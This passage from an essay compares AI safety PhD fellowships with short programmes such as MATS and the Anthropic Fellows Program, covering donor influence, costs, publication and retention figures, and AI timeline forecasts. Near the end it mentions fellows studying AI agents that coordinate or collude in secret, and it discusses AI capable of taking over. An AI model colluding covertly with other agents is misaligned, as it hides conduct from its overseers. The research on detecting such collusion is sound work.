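Ahmed and colleagues give one reason to worry. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. The same circle advises newcomers on their careers, runs the forums where they discuss ideas, makes the forecasts and offers the prizes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two of the study's points: the community's heavy reliance on trust and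 reputation, and the danger of a monoculture in which nearly everyone shares the same blind spots.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise their own field, the study of existential risk. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. In the 2024 version, they object that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of enormous future value, which they say makes sense only on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. They also argue that it suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

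The two also said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over publishing the paper, and that some of the arguments were about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This fear can matter even if nobody threatens a researcher. If colleagues think that criticism might cost the whole institute its funding, they will pressure the critic themselves, and the donor may never find out.

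Critics can use these points to make a strong case against the fellowships. Open Philanthropy read applicants' statements for careful reasoning about AI's long-term impacts, and its readers would naturally find reasoning more careful when it resembled their own. Someone who considered the subject a distraction would rarely apply or win. The donors could therefore end up with a field that agreed with them without ever asking fellows to change what they wrote.

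The same few donors also fund or employ researchers later in their careers. Open Philanthropy funded the AI fellows, gave money to Forethought, supported Aditi Raghunathan's research group and, under its new name, hired David Rhys Bernard. A student who hopes for a grant or job from these donors later has a reason to avoid offending them now.

FLI's definition of its subject illustrates Cremer and Kemp's complaint, because it measures an existential catastrophe by the loss of "humanity's potential". A student who finds this idea muddled or elitist has to write an application in terms they reject. The definition allows some dissent, since it covers work arguing that existing lists of research problems are misguided. An applicant could therefore propose to show that most safety researchers are working on the wrong things, but would have a harder time proposing to show that there is little danger.

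Much of this case concerns what could happen. The disputes over Cremer and Kemp's paper, which did come out, are evidence that researchers feared losing money, but not that a donor punished anyone. Ahmed and colleagues analyse online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, but not PhD fellowships. An important difference is that a PhD student in an ordinary department has a supervisor, examiners and journal referees who mostly don't depend on longtermist donors.

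That makes PhD fellowships a partial remedy for the insularity that critics complain about. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. A funder that sends students to Stanford or University College London at least exposes them to people who will disagree, though not necessarily about the right things. An examiner in machine learning will notice a bad experiment but may have no opinion on whether extinction is likely.

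The awards may have limited fellows' methods more than their conclusions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points out that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A fellow with $10,000 for research could pay for ten such computational papers but not one such study. The paper also finds that existing AI safety fellowships at non-profits and companies train junior researchers effectively but reproduce the field's narrow range of methods. This can happen even if nobody at FLI or Open Philanthropy dislikes psychology, because students choose projects they can pay for.

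*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that safety researchers publish their data and other materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. This would help against shared mistakes in published work, but it wouldn't address research that never began because the researcher didn't get a fellowship.

### The critics whom the donors paid

From the start, Forethought invited both criticism and defences of longtermism. GPI went further and employed a prominent critic, David Thorstad. At least five of his papers on GPI's publication list challenge ideas that longtermists rely on, including the expectation that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Two appeared in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, among the best journals in the field. Thorstad also edited GPI's *Essays on Longtermism* with Jacob Barrett and Hilary Greaves, so he helped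 decide what went into the institute's most substantial book on the subject.

His paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, "High Risk, Low Reward", is a good example because its conclusion is awkward for the donors. One might expect reducing danger to be more valuable the more dangerous the world is. Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* every century and each century we survive has value *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20 percent.

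If we halve the risk for this century only, the chance of surviving it rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the expected value of the future rises by half a century's worth of value, to 4.5*v*. The gain is the same with a starting risk of 2 percent, where halving this century's risk raises the expected value from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, so even eliminating it adds only one century's worth of value.

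If existential risk stays high, surviving this century is worth less, because the survivors go on to face more dangerous centuries. A longtermist can reply that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which would make survival now enormously valuable. But that reply needs an argument, and many funders of existential risk work had been relying on high estimates of the danger to make their case.

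GPI was willing to fund work that reached a conclusion like that, which counts against the idea that donors controlled what its researchers could write. But Thorstad was a staff member, not a fellow. A postdoc with a salary, a contract and papers under review at good journals risks less by annoying people than a second-year student hoping for a renewal. GPI had also met him and read his work before hiring him, whereas a student has to guess what unfamiliar readers will tolerate.

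An institute may be very open to criticism of its calculations but less open to criticism of the framework behind them. The argument above accepts that future people count as much as we do and that we should add up expected value, but disputes how large that value is. Cremer and Kemp reject more of the framework and ask whose interests it serves. No title on GPI's long list suggests an argument of that kind by a member of its staff, although the list includes outside contributions from other traditions, such as a Thomist account of human extinction.

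An institution can also benefit from tolerating a critic, because it can point to him when accused of groupthink. That doesn't make GPI insincere, but one well-known critic could work at an open institute or at one that discourages most others, and we can't observe the people who were discouraged. A shortage of critics doesn't prove pressure either, because someone who finds longtermism implausible has little reason to spend four years refuting it.

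Lloyd's case is therefore better evidence about the fellowships themselves than Thorstad's. Forethought chose him after he had defended the view that we owe more to people closer to us in time, which directly challenges longtermism. Heikkinen's working paper on an objection to strong longtermism is a milder example. At least in philosophy, then, a student could criticise longtermism and still receive a fellowship, though it paid only £5,000.

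The AI fellowships have no known equivalent. None of the 15 papers that FLI credits to its technical PhD fellows has a title suggesting that AI is safer than FLI believes, although FLI chose which papers to list. Open Philanthropy's mandate was broad enough for a fellow to reach that conclusion and act on it. Brown and Aidan Gomez, who went to work on making AI more capable, may have done something like this, but neither appears to have published an argument that Open Philanthropy was wrong about the risk.

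## Is a PhD award a better use of money than a short research programme?

A PhD award is probably not a better use of money than a short research programme if the aim is to get people into AI safety jobs within a few years. MATS, a non-profit that pairs would-be safety researchers with mentors for about three months, has estimated that an extra fellow costs about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy spent on each PhD student. But a doctorate is the normal route to a professorship, so a donor who wants university research groups has to pay for PhDs or hope that someone else will. Nobody appears to have measured which kind of award changes more careers per dollar.

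### What a few months cost

Fellows at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project, with free housing and travel, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, and Anthropic researchers mentor its fellows. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week to fellows starting in May and July 2026, about five times the rate of an Open Phil or Buterin PhD stipend.

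| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to five years | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 or 12 more months | Four months |
| Stipend | $40,000 a year | $19,200 | About $67,000 |
| Research or computing budget | $10,000 a year | $24,000 | About $60,000 |
| Cost per person | About $215,000 on average | $40,800 (estimate for 2026) | About $127,000, before staff time |
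| Who could apply | Current and incoming PhD students | Anyone aged 18 or over | No PhD or publications needed |

The $40,800 figure comes from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who was raising money for the 2026 programmes. It is probably too low now, because the stipend and computing budget that MATS advertises for winter 2027 alone add up to $43,200, though some fellows will not use their full computing budget. It is unclear whether Kidd's figure includes the extra 6 or 12 months that many fellows stay.

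At that price, the $8.7 million Open Philanthropy committed to its five classes would have paid for about 210 places at MATS. But each place lasts only 12 weeks, so MATS spends about $3,400 per week of research, compared with about $1,150 for a five-year PhD award at an expensive university. Kidd describes MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, which paused its own PhD fellowship.

The short programmes provide much more computing power. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing a month, so a fellow gets more for computing in four months than an Open Phil fellow got for all research costs in five years.

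Weekly supervision may not differ much between a PhD and a short programme like MATS. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who keeps the project moving. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* warns that a doctoral student may get only one meeting a week, with a supervisor who may not be an expert on the topic. Still, an hour a week adds up to 12 hours at MATS and more than 200 over a five-year PhD.

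Short programmes are open to more people than PhD awards, but they are about as hard to get into. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 applications for summer 2026, when MATS made about 120 offers. In the previous cohort, 28 percent of applicants gave their level of education as doctoral, so MATS also attracts people who have already had the training a PhD award pays for.

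### How soon the papers come

Twelve weeks is rarely long enough to finish a paper. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that fellows generally felt they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the main programme, which then lasted ten weeks. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found a publication for only 12 of the 87 fellows in a recent cohort about six months after the programme. The table shows how many fellows from older cohorts have since published, grouped by whether they stayed for the extension.

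| Cohort | Main programme only | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Participants who stayed for the extension published more in every cohort, but MATS requires a strong project and a mentor's endorsement for the extension, so they would probably have published more without it. With the extension, the programme takes nine to fifteen months. A donor who wants finished papers should compare a PhD with this extended programme, whose cost is unknown.

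Anthropic's fellows seem to publish faster. More than 65 percent of its about 200 fellows have published work from the programme. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic put the figure for previous cohorts at over 80 percent. The share may have fallen as the programme grew, or the newest fellows may still be writing.

PhD students don't necessarily take longer to produce a paper. Three of FLI's first fellows had a joint paper out a year after their awards. Someone who starts a doctorate with no research experience would usually need more time, because they have to take courses and find a topic.

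### Do the alumni stay in AI safety?

In the largest count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 people from nine programmes and found that about 80 percent still worked in AI safety. Of the 647, 218 came from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which runs fellowships on AI policy. Most of those still in AI safety worked at non-profits. About 30 people, or 4.5 percent, were at frontier labs but not on safety teams.

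Clay calls the 80 percent figure directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data. He relied on his own judgement, not a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The 647 also include people who were still on a fellowship, and so were in AI safety almost by definition.

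MATS's own figures are similar. Kidd reported that 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and MATS now reports 75 percent for those from before 2026. The newer alumni have had less time to find a job, which could explain the drop even if no one left.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 of the roughly 450 alumni around that time chose to respond. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly the engaged and successful ones. Its analysis is also inconsistent. In the table, between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort are at AI safety organisations, but the written conclusions give 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also shows at least half of every cohort at a frontier lab, which is hard to reconcile with Clay's finding that most alumni in the field work at non-profits. Someone probably miscoded the answers.

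These retention figures can change a lot depending on how retention is defined. For its 2024 retrospective, MATS followed up with 18 people about five months after the extension. Eleven were working on AI safety full time, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Retention was 61 percent counting only the full-time group, or 83 percent including those doing some safety-related work.

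None of this can be fairly compared with the 1 to 3 risk-relevant careers among the 11 traced Open Phil fellows. Most of the short programmes' alumni finished within the last few years, while the first Open Phil fellows won their awards in 2018. The short programmes mainly attract people who want to work on AI safety, but most Open Phil fellows had other research goals when they were chosen. Clay also counted any job in AI safety, so his 80 percent doesn't show how many people stayed in universities, which is half of what a PhD award is meant to achieve. FLI's fellows would be a fairer comparison because they all proposed safety research, but most are still students.

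Even a perfect comparison of careers would leave out what people would have done without the money. Clay lists this among his open questions and has asked for help with it. A PhD award costs $215,000, about five times as much as a place at MATS, so it has to do about five times as much good to be equally worthwhile. That is a high bar, but an award might meet it, because one influential professor could be worth many junior researchers.

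### What a doctorate adds

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that a doctorate is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas. Leading a research team requires both skills, and Gleave considers team leaders one of the field's main shortages. He thinks independent research and engineering jobs are usually much worse training for this. Gleave is a former Open Phil fellow who enjoyed his PhD, so he may be generalising from a good experience. But he also accepts that a PhD is not the best preparation for most AI safety roles.

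The short programmes' own staffing supports his point about the shortage. MATS uses about 100 mentors for each cohort of about 120 fellows. If every few new researchers need another experienced one to guide them, short programmes can grow only as fast as the number of mentors does. A doctorate is one way to train mentors, though several years on a good company team might work as well.

A PhD student is also freer to choose a topic. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who pick one and shape it with them. This is an efficient way to produce a paper in four months, but it is unlikely to lead to research that undermines Anthropic's strategy. More than 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company to work on safety full time. Anthropic counts this as a success, though FLI would not. A doctoral student with an outside award can criticise any company without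 risking their income.

In philosophy and economics, a 12-week project is not much of an alternative to a PhD, because universities rarely hire lecturers in either subject without a doctorate. The Anthropic programme has a track in economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), but it leads most naturally to a job in a company or a think tank. The Global Priorities Institute's month in Oxford was also a short programme, and it supplemented a PhD that someone else was paying for.

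People who don't do a PhD often end up with something less attractive than a job at a frontier lab. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from 2024, says that many people finish programmes like MATS without good concrete plans, and argues that a PhD is often better than doing research alone. In a survey that year, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 29 percent of alumni were doing alignment research independently, which usually means living from grant to grant. A PhD would offer them a supervisor and several years of steady income.

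### What it costs the student

A PhD stipend is steady but low. Four months at Anthropic's 2026 rate pay more than a year and a half of a $40,000 stipend, and a permanent job at a frontier lab would pay much more. Students who value the money will need a strong reason to spend five or six years in a university, especially the best students, who have the best offers.

*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* says that a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and that much of the work is solitary. It also says that employers in machine learning and AI safety care little about degrees and want to see good work, which a student can produce during a PhD or elsewhere. MATS alumni seem to agree about what helps. When asked how MATS had benefited them, 32 survey respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

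Most PhD students also can't study the most capable models until companies release them, and they may not know which problems are troubling the people who build them. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public services too, so this disadvantage is easy to overstate. But the fellows talk regularly with people who know the unreleased models, and they get the money to run large experiments. A doctoral student could get some of these benefits through a summer internship, which Open Philanthropy's terms allowed.

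### If AI does the research first

A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and takes five years will finish in 2032, by which time AI may be doing the research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects this almost immediately. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would then rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. If the forecast is right,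 the student's field could be unrecognisable by the end of the first term.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by their 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance by 2032 is presumably much lower, so the student could expect a long career after the PhD.

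The two groups were forecasting somewhat different things. The institute's definition requires AI to beat a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could take over machine learning research years before it met that standard. But this difference explains only part of the gap, because Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will meet a standard about as demanding by the end of 2027.

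The experts were too cautious about at least one short-term question. In April and May 2026, they expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one member's median from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August, three months before the sharp one. A student can't revise the decision to start a five-year PhD every quarter. Still, all of the group's changes in 2026 have been towards earlier dates,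 and the experts' error was in the same direction, so it would be unwise to dismiss the early forecasts.

As a simple model, suppose that someone finishes a short programme in autumn 2027, goes straight into a research job and produces one unit of useful research a year. Someone else starts a PhD at the same time and produces half a unit a year until autumn 2032, then more than one unit a year, because of better training or because they have students of their own. The PhD graduate is two and a half units behind in autumn 2032, and the table shows when they catch up.

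| Units a year after the PhD | Date of catching up |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2042 |
| 1.5 | 2037 |
| 2 | 2035 |
| 3 | Around the end of 2033 |

If AI takes over the research before the date on the right, the short programme was the better choice for that person. This happens in every row under the AI Futures Project's forecast, but under the experts' forecast the PhD was probably the better choice in every row except perhaps the first.

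But early dates give short programmes only a limited advantage. If AI takes over at the end of 2027, the person from the short programme will have had about three months in the job, so neither award will have bought much. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to take over in autumn 2032 or autumn 2050, and that the PhD graduate produces two units a year. The short programme then yields 2.5 units more than the PhD if the date is 2032, and 15.5 fewer if it is 2050. It is the better choice only if a year's research is worth more than six times as much in the 2032 case.

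A PhD award might be the better use of money, but the case for a short programme is stronger if AI takes over soon. Work done just beforehand could affect whether the first AI systems capable of taking over are safe, and few people would have had time to do it. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who agrees could reasonably value a month of safety research in 2027 more than a year of it in 2045. The disagreement over PhDs is therefore partly about when AI might take over and partly about how much one person can achieve quickly.

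*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that timelines are too uncertain to plan around a median date, and that students should think more about how well a particular PhD suits them. This is good advice for a student but less useful to a donor choosing between two programmes, since both will include people who suit their route and people who don't.

Donors can reduce the risk by paying for one year at a time. If AI overtakes the student in 2028, the donor will have spent perhaps $60,000 instead of $300,000, and the student can leave for more urgent work.

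### A newer award for PhD students

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, started a PhD fellowship in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's had been paused for over two years. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for the second class, 35 percent more than for the first. The foundation chose 14 people, about 6 percent of applicants. One plans to look for the circuits that let AI agents coordinate in secret. Another is building a test environment with decoy agents that try to expose collusion.

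This is a cheaper way to support doctorates than Open Philanthropy's was. All fellows get annual budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, but only the "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1 percent of applicants, also get living support, of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. One percent of the 240 applicants is two or three people, so the foundation's living support for the whole class probably comes to no more than $360,000. At least nine of the 14 fellows were already PhD students, one of whom also had a US National Science Foundation fellowship. For most of them, the award probably adds some money and contacts to a PhD they would have done anyway, much as Forethought's did.

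Three of the 14 have also taken part in MATS. Jennifer Za Nzambi and Akash Agrawal were there when the foundation announced their awards, and Aashiq Muhamed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, has taken part twice. Some earlier MATS alumni took the same path, including one who was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a PhD project at Imperial College London. A donor could pay for a few months of research first, then offer PhD awards only to those who turn out to be good at it and want to do more. That would waste less money on people who discover in their second year that they dislike research, but it would delay the PhD by up to a year, which matters a great deal if the AI Futures Project is right.
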